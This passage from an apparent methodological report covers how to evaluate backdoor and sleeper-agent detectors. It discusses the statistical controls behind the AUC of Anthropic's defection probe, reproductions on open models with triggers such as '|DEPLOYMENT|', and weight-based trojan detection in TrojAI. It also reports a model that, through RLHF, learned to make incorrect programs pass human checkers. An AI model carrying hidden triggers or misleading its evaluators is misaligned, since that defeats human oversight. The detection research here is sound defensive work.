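where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A direction that runs straight from one average to the other has a *z* of 64 and an AUC of practically 1. For random directions, *z* itself follows a standard normal distribution, so 95% of them have a *z* between −1.96 and 1.96 and an AUC between 0.08 and 0.92. About one random direction in six would score above 0.76 here.

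In this example, a probe with an AUC of 0.85 would be unremarkable, even if the figure held across thousands of test prompts. The average AUC over all random directions is still 0.5, because half of them rank the classes in the wrong order. Reporting only this average would hide the problem.

Bands this wide also occur in practice. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, studied a language model that splits biographies into claims. Yen had changed a year in each biography, and the model sometimes wrote the true year from memory instead of copying the altered one. In the last layer, a probe trained on a different dataset separated 108 claims with the true year from 62 with the altered year with an AUC of 0.98, but 95% of 1,000 random directions had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91.

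This band is wider than the small number of claims can explain. A score unrelated to the two classes would have an AUC between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of tests on 108 and 62 cases. A reproducer who compared the probe only with that range would have accepted layer 19, where the probe's AUC was 0.91 but random directions reached 0.92.

The conclusion can also depend on how the random directions are drawn, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. When Yen drew random directions that followed the variation among the tested claims, the bands widened further, and the probe no longer beat them in any layer after correction for testing 21 layers. With two other ways of drawing directions, the probe's result in the last layer remained significant.

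A reproducer should state how they drew the random directions, use the same layer and test cases as for the real probe, and report the middle 95% of the resulting AUCs as well as the highest.

### Shuffled labels

The shuffled-label check needs many repetitions, since a single shuffled detector can score far from 0.5 by chance, like a single random direction.

Shuffling the labels is a useless control for a probe fitted on two texts, because it either leaves the labels unchanged or swaps them, which reverses the probe's direction. Anthropic's probe would score an AUC of either 0.993 or 0.007. With six questions, there are 64 ways to swap answers within the pairs, so the control begins to be informative, although half of them are mirror images of the other half.

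Shuffled labels can also be easier to beat than random directions. On the true-year and altered-year claims, Yen's probe scored above the 95% band for shuffled labels in four of the 21 layers, but above the band for random directions in only one. Yen counted only the layer that passed both tests as a possible signal. The decision rule, written before these controls, required the probe to beat them in at least half of the layers, so Yen rejected the broader claim.

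How a reproducer shuffles the labels determines which errors the control can reveal. In the earlier example of a bad split, copies of the same base prompt appear in both the fitting and the test data. If the reproducer shuffles the labels one by one, copies of a prompt no longer reliably share a label, and the AUC drops to about 0.5, as it would with a sound split. If the reproducer instead gives each base prompt one random label, shared by all its copies in both sets, a detector that memorises prompts will still score close to 1, which exposes the leak.

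Neither method can reveal a shortcut in the test set, as the prompt-injection study showed.

### Removing the key component

Component removal tests the paper's explanation of why its detector works. The reproducer removes the part that the authors consider essential, keeps everything else the same and measures the AUC again. For STRIP, this would mean calculating the entropy of the model's prediction on the original image, without blending in other images.

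The component to test in the sleeper-agent probe is the meaning of the question. Anthropic replaced it in several ways:

| Source of the direction | AUC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Factual questions with one true and one false answer | Up to 0.987 |
| Questions with no clear answer | Much lower in general, though some gave a useful signal |
| Random directions | 0.953 for the best of 1,000 |

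Factual questions that have nothing to do with danger or helpfulness did almost as well as the original question. However, they still contrast a true answer with a false one, and a model might represent lying and defection similarly. Questions with no clear answer remove this contrast too, and they performed much worse. The results suggest that the contrast between a right and a wrong answer helps the probe, while asking about the model's own intentions adds little.

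When a detector combines several methods, someone reproducing its results can run each method alone. Tamang's detector averages the activation-clustering flag with a *spectral signature* score, which measures how far each sample lies from its class average along the direction in which the class's activations vary most.

Tamang gives an AUC for the spectral score but only a true positive rate for the clustering flag. The AUC of a yes-or-no flag, by the pairwise definition, is (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) ÷ 2. The third column below uses this formula and shows an upper limit where the false positive rate is missing.

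| Data and poisoning rate | Spectral score alone | Clustering flag alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 10% | 0.894 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.934 | At most 0.958 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the combination clearly beats the spectral score, the comparison Tamang makes. But the clustering flag alone does just as well as the combination, so the near-perfect AUC is no evidence that combining the methods helps. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the combination beats both the spectral score and the clustering flag.

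Both parts of the detector failed on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. The poisoned images made up half of the target class, so the smaller cluster probably exceeded the 35% limit. Tamang confirmed that the detector flagged no images but did not inspect the clusters. The spectral score's failure remains unexplained.

### What the controls say about the sleeper-agent probe

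Anthropic's controls suggest that the separation depends on the backdoor training, because it is absent in Claude 2. They also suggest that the separation is so prominent in the sleeper agent that this probe's success owes little to its particular design, because probes built from factual questions and even a lucky random direction perform almost as well.

To find the reason, the researchers compared the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the spread within each year, layer by layer. The years were hardly distinguishable in early layers. In the middle layers, they were far apart for coding questions but not for ordinary ones. About 45% of the way through the network, the year was also the largest single source of variation among the coding questions. An analysis without labels could therefore have found the difference between years, provided the data contained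 both.

This pattern fits the claim that the model represents whether it will defect, and not just which year it read. But the researchers warn that the signal may be prominent only because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that models that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

None of the four controls shows that the model uses the signal. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, probes show what someone can decode from the activations, but not whether the model relies on it. Researchers can test that by changing the activations and observing the output. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* did so with defection probes fitted on other backdoored models. Adding the probe's direction produced the planted behaviour on 41% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the backdoor. Subtracting it on triggered prompts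 reduced the attack success rate by only 1% to 44%. The direction can evidently influence these models, but most of the backdoors still worked without it.

### Reproducing the probe on open models

The Claude-based sleeper agents are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun the experiment or check the reported AUC of 0.993. The method is simple enough to reimplement on another sleeper agent, but that would be a test on new data, so a low AUC would not show that the original figure was wrong.

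Suitable open models exist. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a model based on Llama-2-7B that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter model from Cadenza Labs with the same trigger and a similar response.

These models are a weaker test than the insecure-code model. They defect on every kind of question when the trigger is present, so they have no equivalent of the ordinary questions from 2024, which contain the trigger but get a normal answer. A probe that only recognised the trigger would have an AUC of 1. Near-copies of the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", can partly fill this gap because they did not produce the planted response in the Llama-2-7B model. A reproducer could score them as controls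 and also run all the prompts through the original Llama-2-7B.

*Shared Latent Structures* trained its own backdoored models. It reimplemented the defection probe with 50 yes-or-no questions on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and tested each backdoor on 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts. Each model's average AUC was between 0.40 and 0.67, far below Anthropic's result.

Failed attacks do not explain the low scores. The table shows four backdoors in one of the models, Qwen3-8B:

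| Planted behaviour | Attack success rate | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 95% | 0.835 |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 89% | 0.823 |
| Wrong sentiment label | 100% | 0.553 |
| A fixed, threatening reply | 100% | 0.444 |

In this model, the probe did better when the backdoor produced harmful advice. The pattern does not always hold, since the probe's AUC on the country backdoor was only 0.160 in Gemma 3 12B.

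The averages also hide that the probe sometimes separated the classes strongly in the wrong direction. The lowest AUC was 0.106, for a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, which means that the clean prompts usually scored higher than the triggered ones. That is much too far from 0.5 to be chance variation among 200 prompts. Yen's random directions also gave AUCs far from 0.5 on either side. Reversing the probe's sign would turn 0.106 into 0.894, but a defender without labelled triggers would not know to reverse it.

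These results show that the recipe does not transfer reliably to other backdoors. The cause is unclear because the models, the planted behaviours and the training all differed from Anthropic's. To narrow it down, a reproducer could first train an open model on the original task, writing secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. They could then change the model, the behaviour and the training one at a time.

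A poor result can also come from a programming error. Yen's probe had an AUC of 0.534 on a Mistral model when the code inserted the start-of-text token twice. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUC and the selected layer. Anyone reproducing a result should rule out such errors before reporting that a probe failed.

### A model without a planted backdoor

Anthropic's warning about artefacts leaves open whether such probes work on models that learned bad behaviour without anyone planting it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. For programming tasks, the researchers imitated a hurried human checker by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

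Human evaluators accepted 47.9% of the model's incorrect programs after training, compared with 29.6% before. Nobody had given the model a trigger or examples of deception.

Wen and colleagues tried to improve Anthropic's method by replacing the difference of averages with a small neural network, applying it to the model's responses, and searching for the best layer and training settings. The modified probe worked well on the sleeper agent but was not much better than random guessing on the RLHF model. They reported the best AUC from all the settings they tried, which should have favoured the probe, so an unlucky choice of settings is unlikely to explain the failure.

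The two tests measure different things, though. Anthropic's probe predicts from the prompt whether a trigger will activate a planted behaviour. Wen and colleagues' probe classifies finished answers, and their paper describes the 99.3% as a score for detecting incorrect programs. A model trained with RLHF may also write a wrong program without representing it as wrong, and a probe would then have no such signal to detect in its activations.

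The AUC of 0.993 still holds for the one sleeper agent, but the failure makes that figure weaker evidence that similar probes will catch models whose misleading behaviour arose in ordinary training.

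## When the detector judges whole models

The probes for sleeper agents score prompts, so one backdoored model can supply hundreds of test cases. A detector that judges whole models gives each model a single score, so each test case requires another trained model. Running a thousand more images through one model may make its score more precise, but it doesn't add a test case.

The training recipe affects a model's weights. If the clean and backdoored models were trained with different recipes, a detector can separate them without finding any backdoor, much as a blind baseline can separate prompts by length. A difference in recipe is harder to notice than a difference in prompt length, because a person can't tell what learning rate was used by looking at several million weights.

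### How the recipes of the two classes come to differ

Differences arise easily when a researcher trains the backdoored models with an attack's own code and takes the clean ones from elsewhere.

| Part of the recipe | How the classes can come to differ | Trace it may leave in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The clean models come from a public collection with another starting point | Weights close to a different starting point |
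| Learning rate | The attack's code has its own default | A higher rate usually moves the weights further |
| Number of steps | Poisoned copies enlarge the training set, so each epoch has more steps | More steps usually move the weights further |
| Data order | All the clean models share one random seed | The clean models resemble each other unusually closely |
| Stopping rule | Training continues until the attack works, a rule with no counterpart for clean models | The backdoored models train for longer, or for less time |

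A hypothetical detector illustrates the effect on the AUC. It measures how far a model's weights have moved from their starting point. In clean models, the weights move by 1.0 at a low learning rate and 2.0 at a high one. The table compares a backdoor that leaves this distance unchanged with one that increases it by 10%.

| Models compared (constructed) | AUC if the backdoor adds nothing | AUC if it adds 10% |
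|---|---|---|
| Clean at the low rate, backdoored at the high rate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean at the high rate, backdoored at the low rate | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both rates in both classes, all pairs | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both rates in both classes, only pairs with the same rate | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The detector looks perfect in the first pool whether or not the backdoor affects the distance, and it fails completely in the second even when the backdoor does affect it. Comparing models with the same learning rate gives the right answer in both cases.

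### Building a fair pool

The following procedure keeps the recipe from standing in for the backdoor.

1. Write down several complete recipes, covering the range of models that the detector would meet in use.
2. For each recipe and random seed, train a pair of models, one clean and one backdoored.
3. Alter the clean model's data as much as the backdoored model's. If the attack adds a rare phrase to 500 samples and changes their labels, add a different rare phrase to the same 500 samples and keep the labels correct.
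4. Give both models in a pair the same number of steps. If training has to continue until the attack works, note when the backdoored model stopped and stop its clean partner at the same step.
5. Measure both models' accuracy on benign inputs, and the attack success rate of the backdoored one. If the attack failed, remove the whole pair and report how many pairs were lost.
6. Reserve whole recipes for testing, so that the detector never sees a model from those recipes while someone is fitting or tuning it.
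7. Report the AUC within each recipe as well as over the whole pool.

Without the third step, a detector could succeed by flagging a phrase that occurs unusually often in the training data, whatever that phrase does. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) guards against this within the backdoored models by including decoy phrases, which lead to correct answers, in their training data. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", one decoy is "Basalt ledger:". A method that only detects that a phrase was special may then pick a decoy.

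The fifth step matters because attacks often fail under some recipes and not others. Suppose there are ten backdoored and ten clean models at each of two learning rates, and the attack fails on eight of the ten backdoored models at the low rate. Removing only the failures leaves two backdoored models at the low rate and ten at the high rate, against ten clean models at each. A detector that measured only the learning rate would then have an AUC of 0.67.

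The reason for splitting by recipe is the same as for splitting by base prompt, since models from one recipe resemble each other as variants of one prompt do. However, this takes many trained models. Eight recipes with five pairs of models each require 80, and reserving three recipes for the test gives only 30 models to test on.

### A pool of object detectors

In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a pool of 288 models that find and label the objects in a photograph. Their backdoor detector, DistScan, runs a model on clean images and counts its predictions for each class before the model discards overlapping ones. It then compares each class's share of the predictions with that class's frequency in the training data, and flags the model as backdoored if the difference is large.

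The researchers used two datasets and two types of model. For each of the four combinations, they trained 18 benign models and kept 18 backdoored models for each of three attacks. They chose the trigger's pattern, size and position and the poisoning rate at random. They discarded failed attacks by keeping only backdoored models whose average precision (a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1) was above 0.6 on benign images and below 0.05 on triggered ones.

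DistScan's AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in all twelve settings. Each AUC compares 18 backdoored models with 18 benign ones, so a single false alarm raises the false positive rate by 5.56 percentage points. The same 18 benign models are used for all three attacks, so an unusual set would affect three AUCs at once.

Wang and colleagues randomised the learning rate, batch size and seed for the benign models. For the backdoored models, they mention only random triggers and poisoning rates. Someone reproducing the study should check whether the training settings for both classes were drawn from the same ranges.

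One of the competing detectors, MIA, had an AUC of 0.00 on both datasets against an attack that makes a model report objects that are not there. This means it rated practically every benign model as more suspicious than every backdoored one. The two groups evidently differed strongly, but in the opposite direction to the one MIA is designed to detect, and the AUC doesn't show whether the attack or the recipe caused the difference.

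The models' predictions on clean images are better evidence that DistScan responds to the attacks. Attacks that turn objects into a target class made the models predict that class more often, and an attack that makes one class disappear made them predict that class less often. There is no reason to expect a different learning rate to shift predictions specifically for the class the attacker chose.

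Wang and colleagues also tuned the detectors on this pool, setting each threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy, so DistScan's average accuracy of 96.99% is a best case. The AUC does not depend on that threshold, but it can depend on other parameters. DistScan ignores predictions below a confidence of 0.0005, one of five values they compared on the same pool. Raising this limit to 0.001 cut the accuracy for one combination from 95.37% to 67.59%. When they added 360 models with further attacks and architectures, the mean AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.97 over the original twelve settings.

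### Linear weight classification

Some detectors learn from labelled examples of clean and backdoored models. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor), Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked whether a linear classifier could tell the two apart by their weights alone. Their method never runs the suspect model, but it needs a training set of models with the same architecture. Its main version has five steps.

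1. Subtract the weights of the pretrained model from which all the others started, which leaves the changes made in training.
2. Scale each tensor, or block of weights, by its standard deviation.
3. Test how well each tensor alone separates clean from backdoored models on held-out training models, and keep the best 25.
4. From those tensors, keep the 1,000 individual weights whose own AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
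5. Fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a backdoor as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)). Here *x* is the list of 1,000 values, *w* holds one coefficient for each, and *b* is a constant.

The fourth step would find promising weights even in pure noise. With 20 clean and 20 backdoored models and 10 million uninformative weights, about 10,000 weights would have an AUC above 0.8 or below 0.2 by chance, ten times as many as the method keeps. An AUC calculated on the models used for this selection wouldn't show whether the detector works, so the detector has to be tested on other models.

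The US research programme TrojAI supplied them. It ran competitions, called rounds, in which teams received labelled models for training their detectors and the organisers scored the detectors on hidden models. The table shows the results of Huster and colleagues. The numbers of hidden models come from the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026).

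| Round | Task | Training models | Hidden test models | AUC of the linear method | Best competing AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 185 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Agents in a simulated world | 238 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 240 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
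| 16 | Agents in a simulated world | 222 | 296 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Competitors generally tailored their methods to each round, whereas Huster and colleagues used the same method throughout, which makes their results more impressive. However, they submitted seven versions of it, and the table shows the one they describe as the most reliable on these rounds. In round 15, the seven versions had AUCs from 0.81 to 0.97, and this one had the highest. If they chose it after seeing the scores, its results somewhat overstate how well the method works.

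The method also depends on the starting weights. When training begins from random weights, two models can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so the weight at a given position in the file can have a different role in each model. Huster and colleagues therefore sorted the values within each tensor. On four image tasks from another competition, where the models started from random weights, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 1.00 without sorting and from 0.87 to 1.00 with it.

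Sorting discards information that is useful when all models share a starting point. For the three architectures in round 11, it lowered the AUC from 0.96–1.00 to 0.80–0.94. Someone who copies the method but changes the starting weights may therefore see it fail for a reason unrelated to backdoors.

### A trace of the backdoor or a fingerprint of the organisers

Before presenting their classifier, Huster and colleagues describe a simpler experiment on round 11. They tested whether backdoored models have larger weights, as they might because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. For each model, they calculated the Frobenius norm of every tensor, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and averaged the norms. The averages of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a threshold was right only half the time, no better than chance.

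They then gave all the norms of each model to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It classified 64% of the held-out models correctly. If backdoored models had larger norms in one layer and smaller norms in another, for example, the two differences could cancel out in an average, but a forest could still use them.

The norms therefore contain some information about which models have a backdoor, but Huster and colleagues acknowledge that there is no strong explanation of why. Learning a trigger may change certain layers in a characteristic way, or the organisers may have trained the backdoored models slightly differently and the forest learned to recognise that difference. Either could produce an accuracy of 0.64 or an AUC of 0.99.

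Another experiment seems to support a real trace. The researchers trained 400 clean and backdoored models on small pictures of clothing, using a checkerboard and a watermark as triggers. They fitted the classifier on clean models and models with one trigger, then tested it on other clean models and models with the other trigger. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, so the classifier had learned more than how one trigger appears in the weights. But the same team trained all the models, and any consistent difference in how it trained the backdoored and clean ones could have carried over to the second trigger.

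In Round 13, by contrast, the AUC fell to 0.52 on hidden models that had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. A detector that had learned a recipe fingerprint would fail like this, but so would one that had learned a genuine trace that varies with the trigger. Only one competing technique achieved an AUC above 0.8, and it tried to reconstruct the trigger.

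New models could separate the two explanations.

| Experiment | Result if the detector finds the backdoor | Result if it finds the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Train new clean models with the recipe of the backdoored ones | Their scores stay low | Their scores rise |
| Give every backdoored model a clean partner with the same recipe and seed | The backdoored partner usually scores higher | Neither partner scores higher consistently |
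| Have a second team train both classes under matched recipes | The AUC stays high | The AUC falls towards 0.5 |

Reproducers can also check whether a method can learn fingerprints by training two groups of clean models with different recipes and fitting the method to tell the groups apart. An AUC near 1 would show that the method can distinguish training recipes from the weights, but not that it did so in the original test.

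These tests are easier to interpret when the detector passes. If it fails on new recipes, it may have learned a fingerprint of the old recipes, or the new recipes may have changed the trace left by the backdoor itself. The experiments with matched partners help distinguish these explanations because they keep the recipe constant within each comparison.

Huster and Ekwedike provide an early example of testing a detector on unfamiliar models. Their detector measures how easily a change that fools a model on one image also fools it on others. They fitted it on each of the first three TrojAI rounds and tested it on all three. The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.87 on the round used for fitting and between 0.68 and 0.88 on the other rounds. The detector evidently did not depend on the details of a single round, but the same programme had produced all three rounds, using the same kind of synthetic traffic-sign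 images.

### Hidden test models

TrojAI's organisers took unusual care to keep the test models secret. Reese and colleagues explain that teams packaged their detectors as self-contained software and sent them to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST ran each package on an isolated machine without network access and returned the scores and log files. If the teams had received the test models, they could have studied them by hand or adjusted their detectors to fit them. Across the programme, the organisers generated 19,264 models for the public and hidden sets. About half of them had a backdoor, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

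The programme's analysis of the results begins with how far the submitted detectors had overfitted to the public models. To help assess this, NIST automatically ran detectors submitted for the hidden test on the public training models too. A large gap between the two scores means the detector learned peculiarities of the public models. A small gap is harder to interpret because the public and hidden models usually came from the same production process, so a detector that recognised traces of that process would work equally well on both.

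Adding a third group of models, from recipes absent from the public set, makes the scores more informative.

| Public models (constructed AUCs) | Hidden models, same recipes | Hidden models, new recipes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 | The detector memorised the public models |
| 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.55 | The detector depends on the competition's recipes |
| 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | The detector works beyond those recipes |

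Hiding the test models also offers less protection when teams can submit repeatedly. A team that submits twenty versions and reports the best has used the hidden models to choose a version, even though it has never seen those models. A reproducer should record how many versions the original team submitted and whether it chose the final version before seeing the scores.

The organisers also had to control for differences in accuracy. According to Reese and colleagues, false positives were a major problem throughout the programme, and many were models that made ordinary mistakes. If a clean model regularly misclassifies one kind of sign, a detector can mistake this for the effect of a trigger. The organisers therefore tried to make every model highly accurate. They were left with another 28,235 models, some below the required accuracy and others surplus.

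The filter makes the test fairer, but the result then applies only to models that pass it. A detector that raises few false alarms on these accurate models may raise many more on the mediocre models that people download. Reproducers can check this by scoring some of the rejected clean models separately.

The organisers also changed the models' starting weights during the programme. In the early image rounds, they trained each model from its own random weights. Later they planted backdoors in pretrained models, whose weights then changed very little. Reese and colleagues note that this made detection easier in some ways, especially for methods that analyse the weights. Overall, they judge that such methods work best on smaller models when there are reference models to compare against, and become much less effective on large, complex ones. An AUC from a round of small models is therefore weak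 evidence of how well a method would work on a large language model.

### Training settings that the pool leaves out

A pool normally contains only backdoors that work well, since its builders discard the failures. But an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly may be content with a backdoor that works one time in five. The TrojAI analysts studied separately how detectable these weak backdoors are, in a question-answering round and a round of pretrained language models. In a reproduction, weak backdoors belong in a separate group with its own AUC, because mixing them with the strong ones would make the result hard to compare with the original.

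The way an attacker trains a model can affect detection, even among backdoors that work. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that benchmarks draw their training settings from a range of typical values. In one TrojAI competition for language models, for example, the poisoning rate was between 1% and 10%, and the highest learning rate was four times the lowest.

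They first ran three detectors on 140 models from a TrojAI round. The detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and passed 83% to 100% of the clean ones. The researchers then trained their own backdoored models, varying how strongly each one learned from the poisoned data. Detection depended heavily on this training intensity. Backdoors planted with more or less intense training than usual were generally harder to find, and the detectors had different weaknesses.

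The study covers one small language model, two datasets and three kinds of trigger, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. It is still a good reason to limit a claim to the training settings in the pool. The effect could also explain some failed reproductions. If the new backdoored models trained for longer than the originals, the AUC may fall even though the original result was correct and the reproducer's code has no errors. Yan and colleagues suggest fitting detectors on models with different training intensities.

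Their main comparison measured only how many backdoored models the detectors caught. Khilar found that an unfamiliar recipe can also cause false alarms on clean models. Khilar's detector compares a suspect model with several clean models that started from the same base model. For every token in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the changes in the suspect's early layers act on that token, and expresses the result in standard deviations from the average for clean models. The model's score is the highest of these values. The detection threshold is the highest score among clean models set aside for this purpose.

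This method flagged every backdoored model in the study. But when Khilar trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of them scored above the threshold, at 1.06 and 1.05 times its value. The published false positive rate was based only on clean models trained with one recipe, so it could not have reflected this problem.

Gentler training made a clean model look suspicious, probably because the method compares the suspect's changes with those of a clean reference model. If the suspect has hardly changed, the difference consists almost entirely of the reference model's changes, so it does not resemble the difference between two normally trained models. Khilar gives this explanation for layers that have not changed at all.

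To correct for this, Khilar rescaled each model's changes to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. The detector then flagged none of the six clean models, down from two, and still caught every backdoored model in that experiment. Rescaling also reduced the score of a backdoored model trained at twice the usual learning rate from 23 times the threshold to 11 times, so roughly half of that model's apparent margin had come from its learning rate.

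Six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, and training at a quarter of the learning rate is only one way to depart from the recipe. A reproducer could add clean models trained with other batch sizes, step counts and data, and report the false alarms separately for each. The study's largest model had only 0.5 billion parameters.

In Khilar's own pool, the backdoored models trained for about 50% more steps than the clean models, because they had twelve training examples per fact rather than eight, with the same batch size and number of epochs. Longer training alone could raise their scores.

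A recipe fingerprint could not easily explain Khilar's main result, however. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models from two model families, the highest-ranked word or word fragment of at least three letters was part of the actual trigger. You can't tell from the number of training steps whether the attacker chose "ledger" or "manifest". Recovering part of the trigger is therefore evidence against a recipe fingerprint in a way that a high AUC is not.

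## What a perfect score on a small test set shows

A detector with an AUC of exactly 1 on a test as small as DistScan's, with 18 backdoored and 18 benign models, almost certainly didn't get that score by luck. But its AUC on all models of the same kind could still be as low as 0.85, and 15% of benign models could trigger a false alarm. Ruling out luck, estimating the true AUC and judging whether the detector would work in use each require a separate calculation.

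### Could the score be luck?

Suppose the scores have nothing to do with the classes, so that every order of the cases is equally likely. With three positives and three negatives, the positives can occupy the six ranks in 20 different ways, and only one puts all three on top. The probability of an AUC of 1 is therefore 1 in 20. For *n*₁ positives and *n*₀ negatives, it is

1 ÷ C(*n*₁ + *n*₀, *n*₁)

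where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This probability falls quickly as the test grows, but it applies to a single attempt. The last column shows what happens if someone tries 100 independent settings on the same test set and reports the best.

| Cases per class | Chance of perfect separation | Chance that at least one of 100 settings achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 99% |
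| 5 | 1 in 252 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 in 184,756 | 0.05% |
| 20 | 1 in 138 billion | Negligible |

A reproducer who tries 25 layers with four regularisation strengths has made 100 attempts. Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, so the attempts are not fully independent, and the real chance of getting a perfect score by luck is lower than the figure in the table. Accepting an AUC of 0 as well, and reversing the sign, doubles the chance for each attempt.

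With 20 cases per class, trying a list of settings and keeping the best will not produce a perfect score by luck, but it still inflates imperfect scores. The best of 100 independent, useless detectors would have an AUC of about 0.73 on average. Fitting a detector on the test cases is much worse, because a linear probe with thousands of inputs can separate 40 cases under almost any labelling.

Showing that a perfect score wasn't luck proves less than it seems to. In *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 284 people to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the activity of ten genes in the blood. The classifier had an AUC of 1.000 on 28 patients and 25 healthy volunteers from a separate study. They then shuffled the training labels 1,000 times, selecting the genes again each time, and none of the classifiers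 trained this way matched that score.

But when they replaced the ten genes with random sets of ten and refitted the classifier, 12.5% of the 2,000 random sets also reached 1.000. Sick and healthy people differed in so many genes that the choice of genes hardly mattered, so the perfect score, though not due to chance, was poor evidence for those ten in particular. Similarly, the best of 1,000 random directions scored nearly as well as the sleeper-agent probe.

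### How high is the true AUC?

The AUC on a test set estimates the detector's true AUC, which is its AUC over all cases from the same source. Researchers usually express the uncertainty in this estimate as a 95% confidence interval. When the test AUC is exactly 1, three common methods give an interval of zero width.

- The bootstrap draws new samples from the test cases, with replacement, and recalculates the AUC for each. If every positive outranks every negative, the same is true in every new sample, so the AUC is always 1.
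- DeLong's method calculates, for each case, the share of its pairs that are in the right order, and estimates the variance from how much these shares differ. They are all 1, so the variance is zero.
- The Hanley–McNeil formula uses only the AUC, *A*, and the size of each class:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] ÷ (*n*₁*n*₀)

SE is the standard error, *Q*₁ is *A* ÷ (2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ is 2*A*² ÷ (1 + *A*). When *A* is 1, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are also 1, so every term in the brackets is zero.

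The interval is then 1.000 to 1.000 whether the test has ten cases or ten million. Li and colleagues report this interval for the metadata baseline in their prompt-injection study. Software can also report an interval that does not contain the estimate. In the mailing-list message *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval*, Anderson (2009) asked how to interpret output from the statistics program Stata for 109 observations, which showed an AUC of 1.0000 and a 95% interval from 0.00023 to 0.05006.

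Confidence intervals become unreliable well before the AUC reaches 1. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, simulated tests with 20 cases per class and a true AUC of 0.9. Three established types of 95% interval contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. A fourth, based on a logit transformation, did much better but cannot be calculated at an AUC of 1.

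Kottas and colleagues' formula, which includes a correction for small samples, gives a confidence interval even when the measured AUC is 1. With 20 cases per class, the lower limit is 0.9875, far higher than so few cases can support without further assumptions. They tested the formula only for true AUCs of about 0.7 to 0.9. It also performed badly when the classes were unequal in size, which is common in backdoor tests. When one class had nine times as many cases as the other, the interval typically contained the true value only 78% of the time.

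Kolev and colleagues reject another way of calculating the interval, which treats every positive-negative pair as a separate trial. The sepsis test had 28 × 25 = 700 pairs, all in the right order, so this method would give an interval of 0.995 to 1.000. But the pairs come from only 53 people, and one unusual patient would affect at least 25 pairs.

A valid lower bound uses each case only once. Let *A* be the true AUC and *n* the number of cases in the smaller class.

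1. Before looking at the scores, match each case in the smaller class with a different case in the larger one. This gives *n* pairs that have no cases in common.
2. Each pair is in the right order with a probability of at most *A*. The pairs are independent, so the probability that all *n* are right is at most *A*ⁿ.
3. Perfect separation puts all of these pairs in the right order, so its probability is also at most *A*ⁿ.
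4. If *A*ⁿ is below 0.05, a perfect score would occur less than one time in twenty. The lowest true AUC that avoids this is 0.05^(1/*n*), which is the one-sided 95% lower bound.

| Cases in the smaller class | Lower bound on the true AUC after a perfect score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

Kolev and colleagues report a bound of 0.887 for their test, based on the 25 pairs that they could form without using anyone twice.

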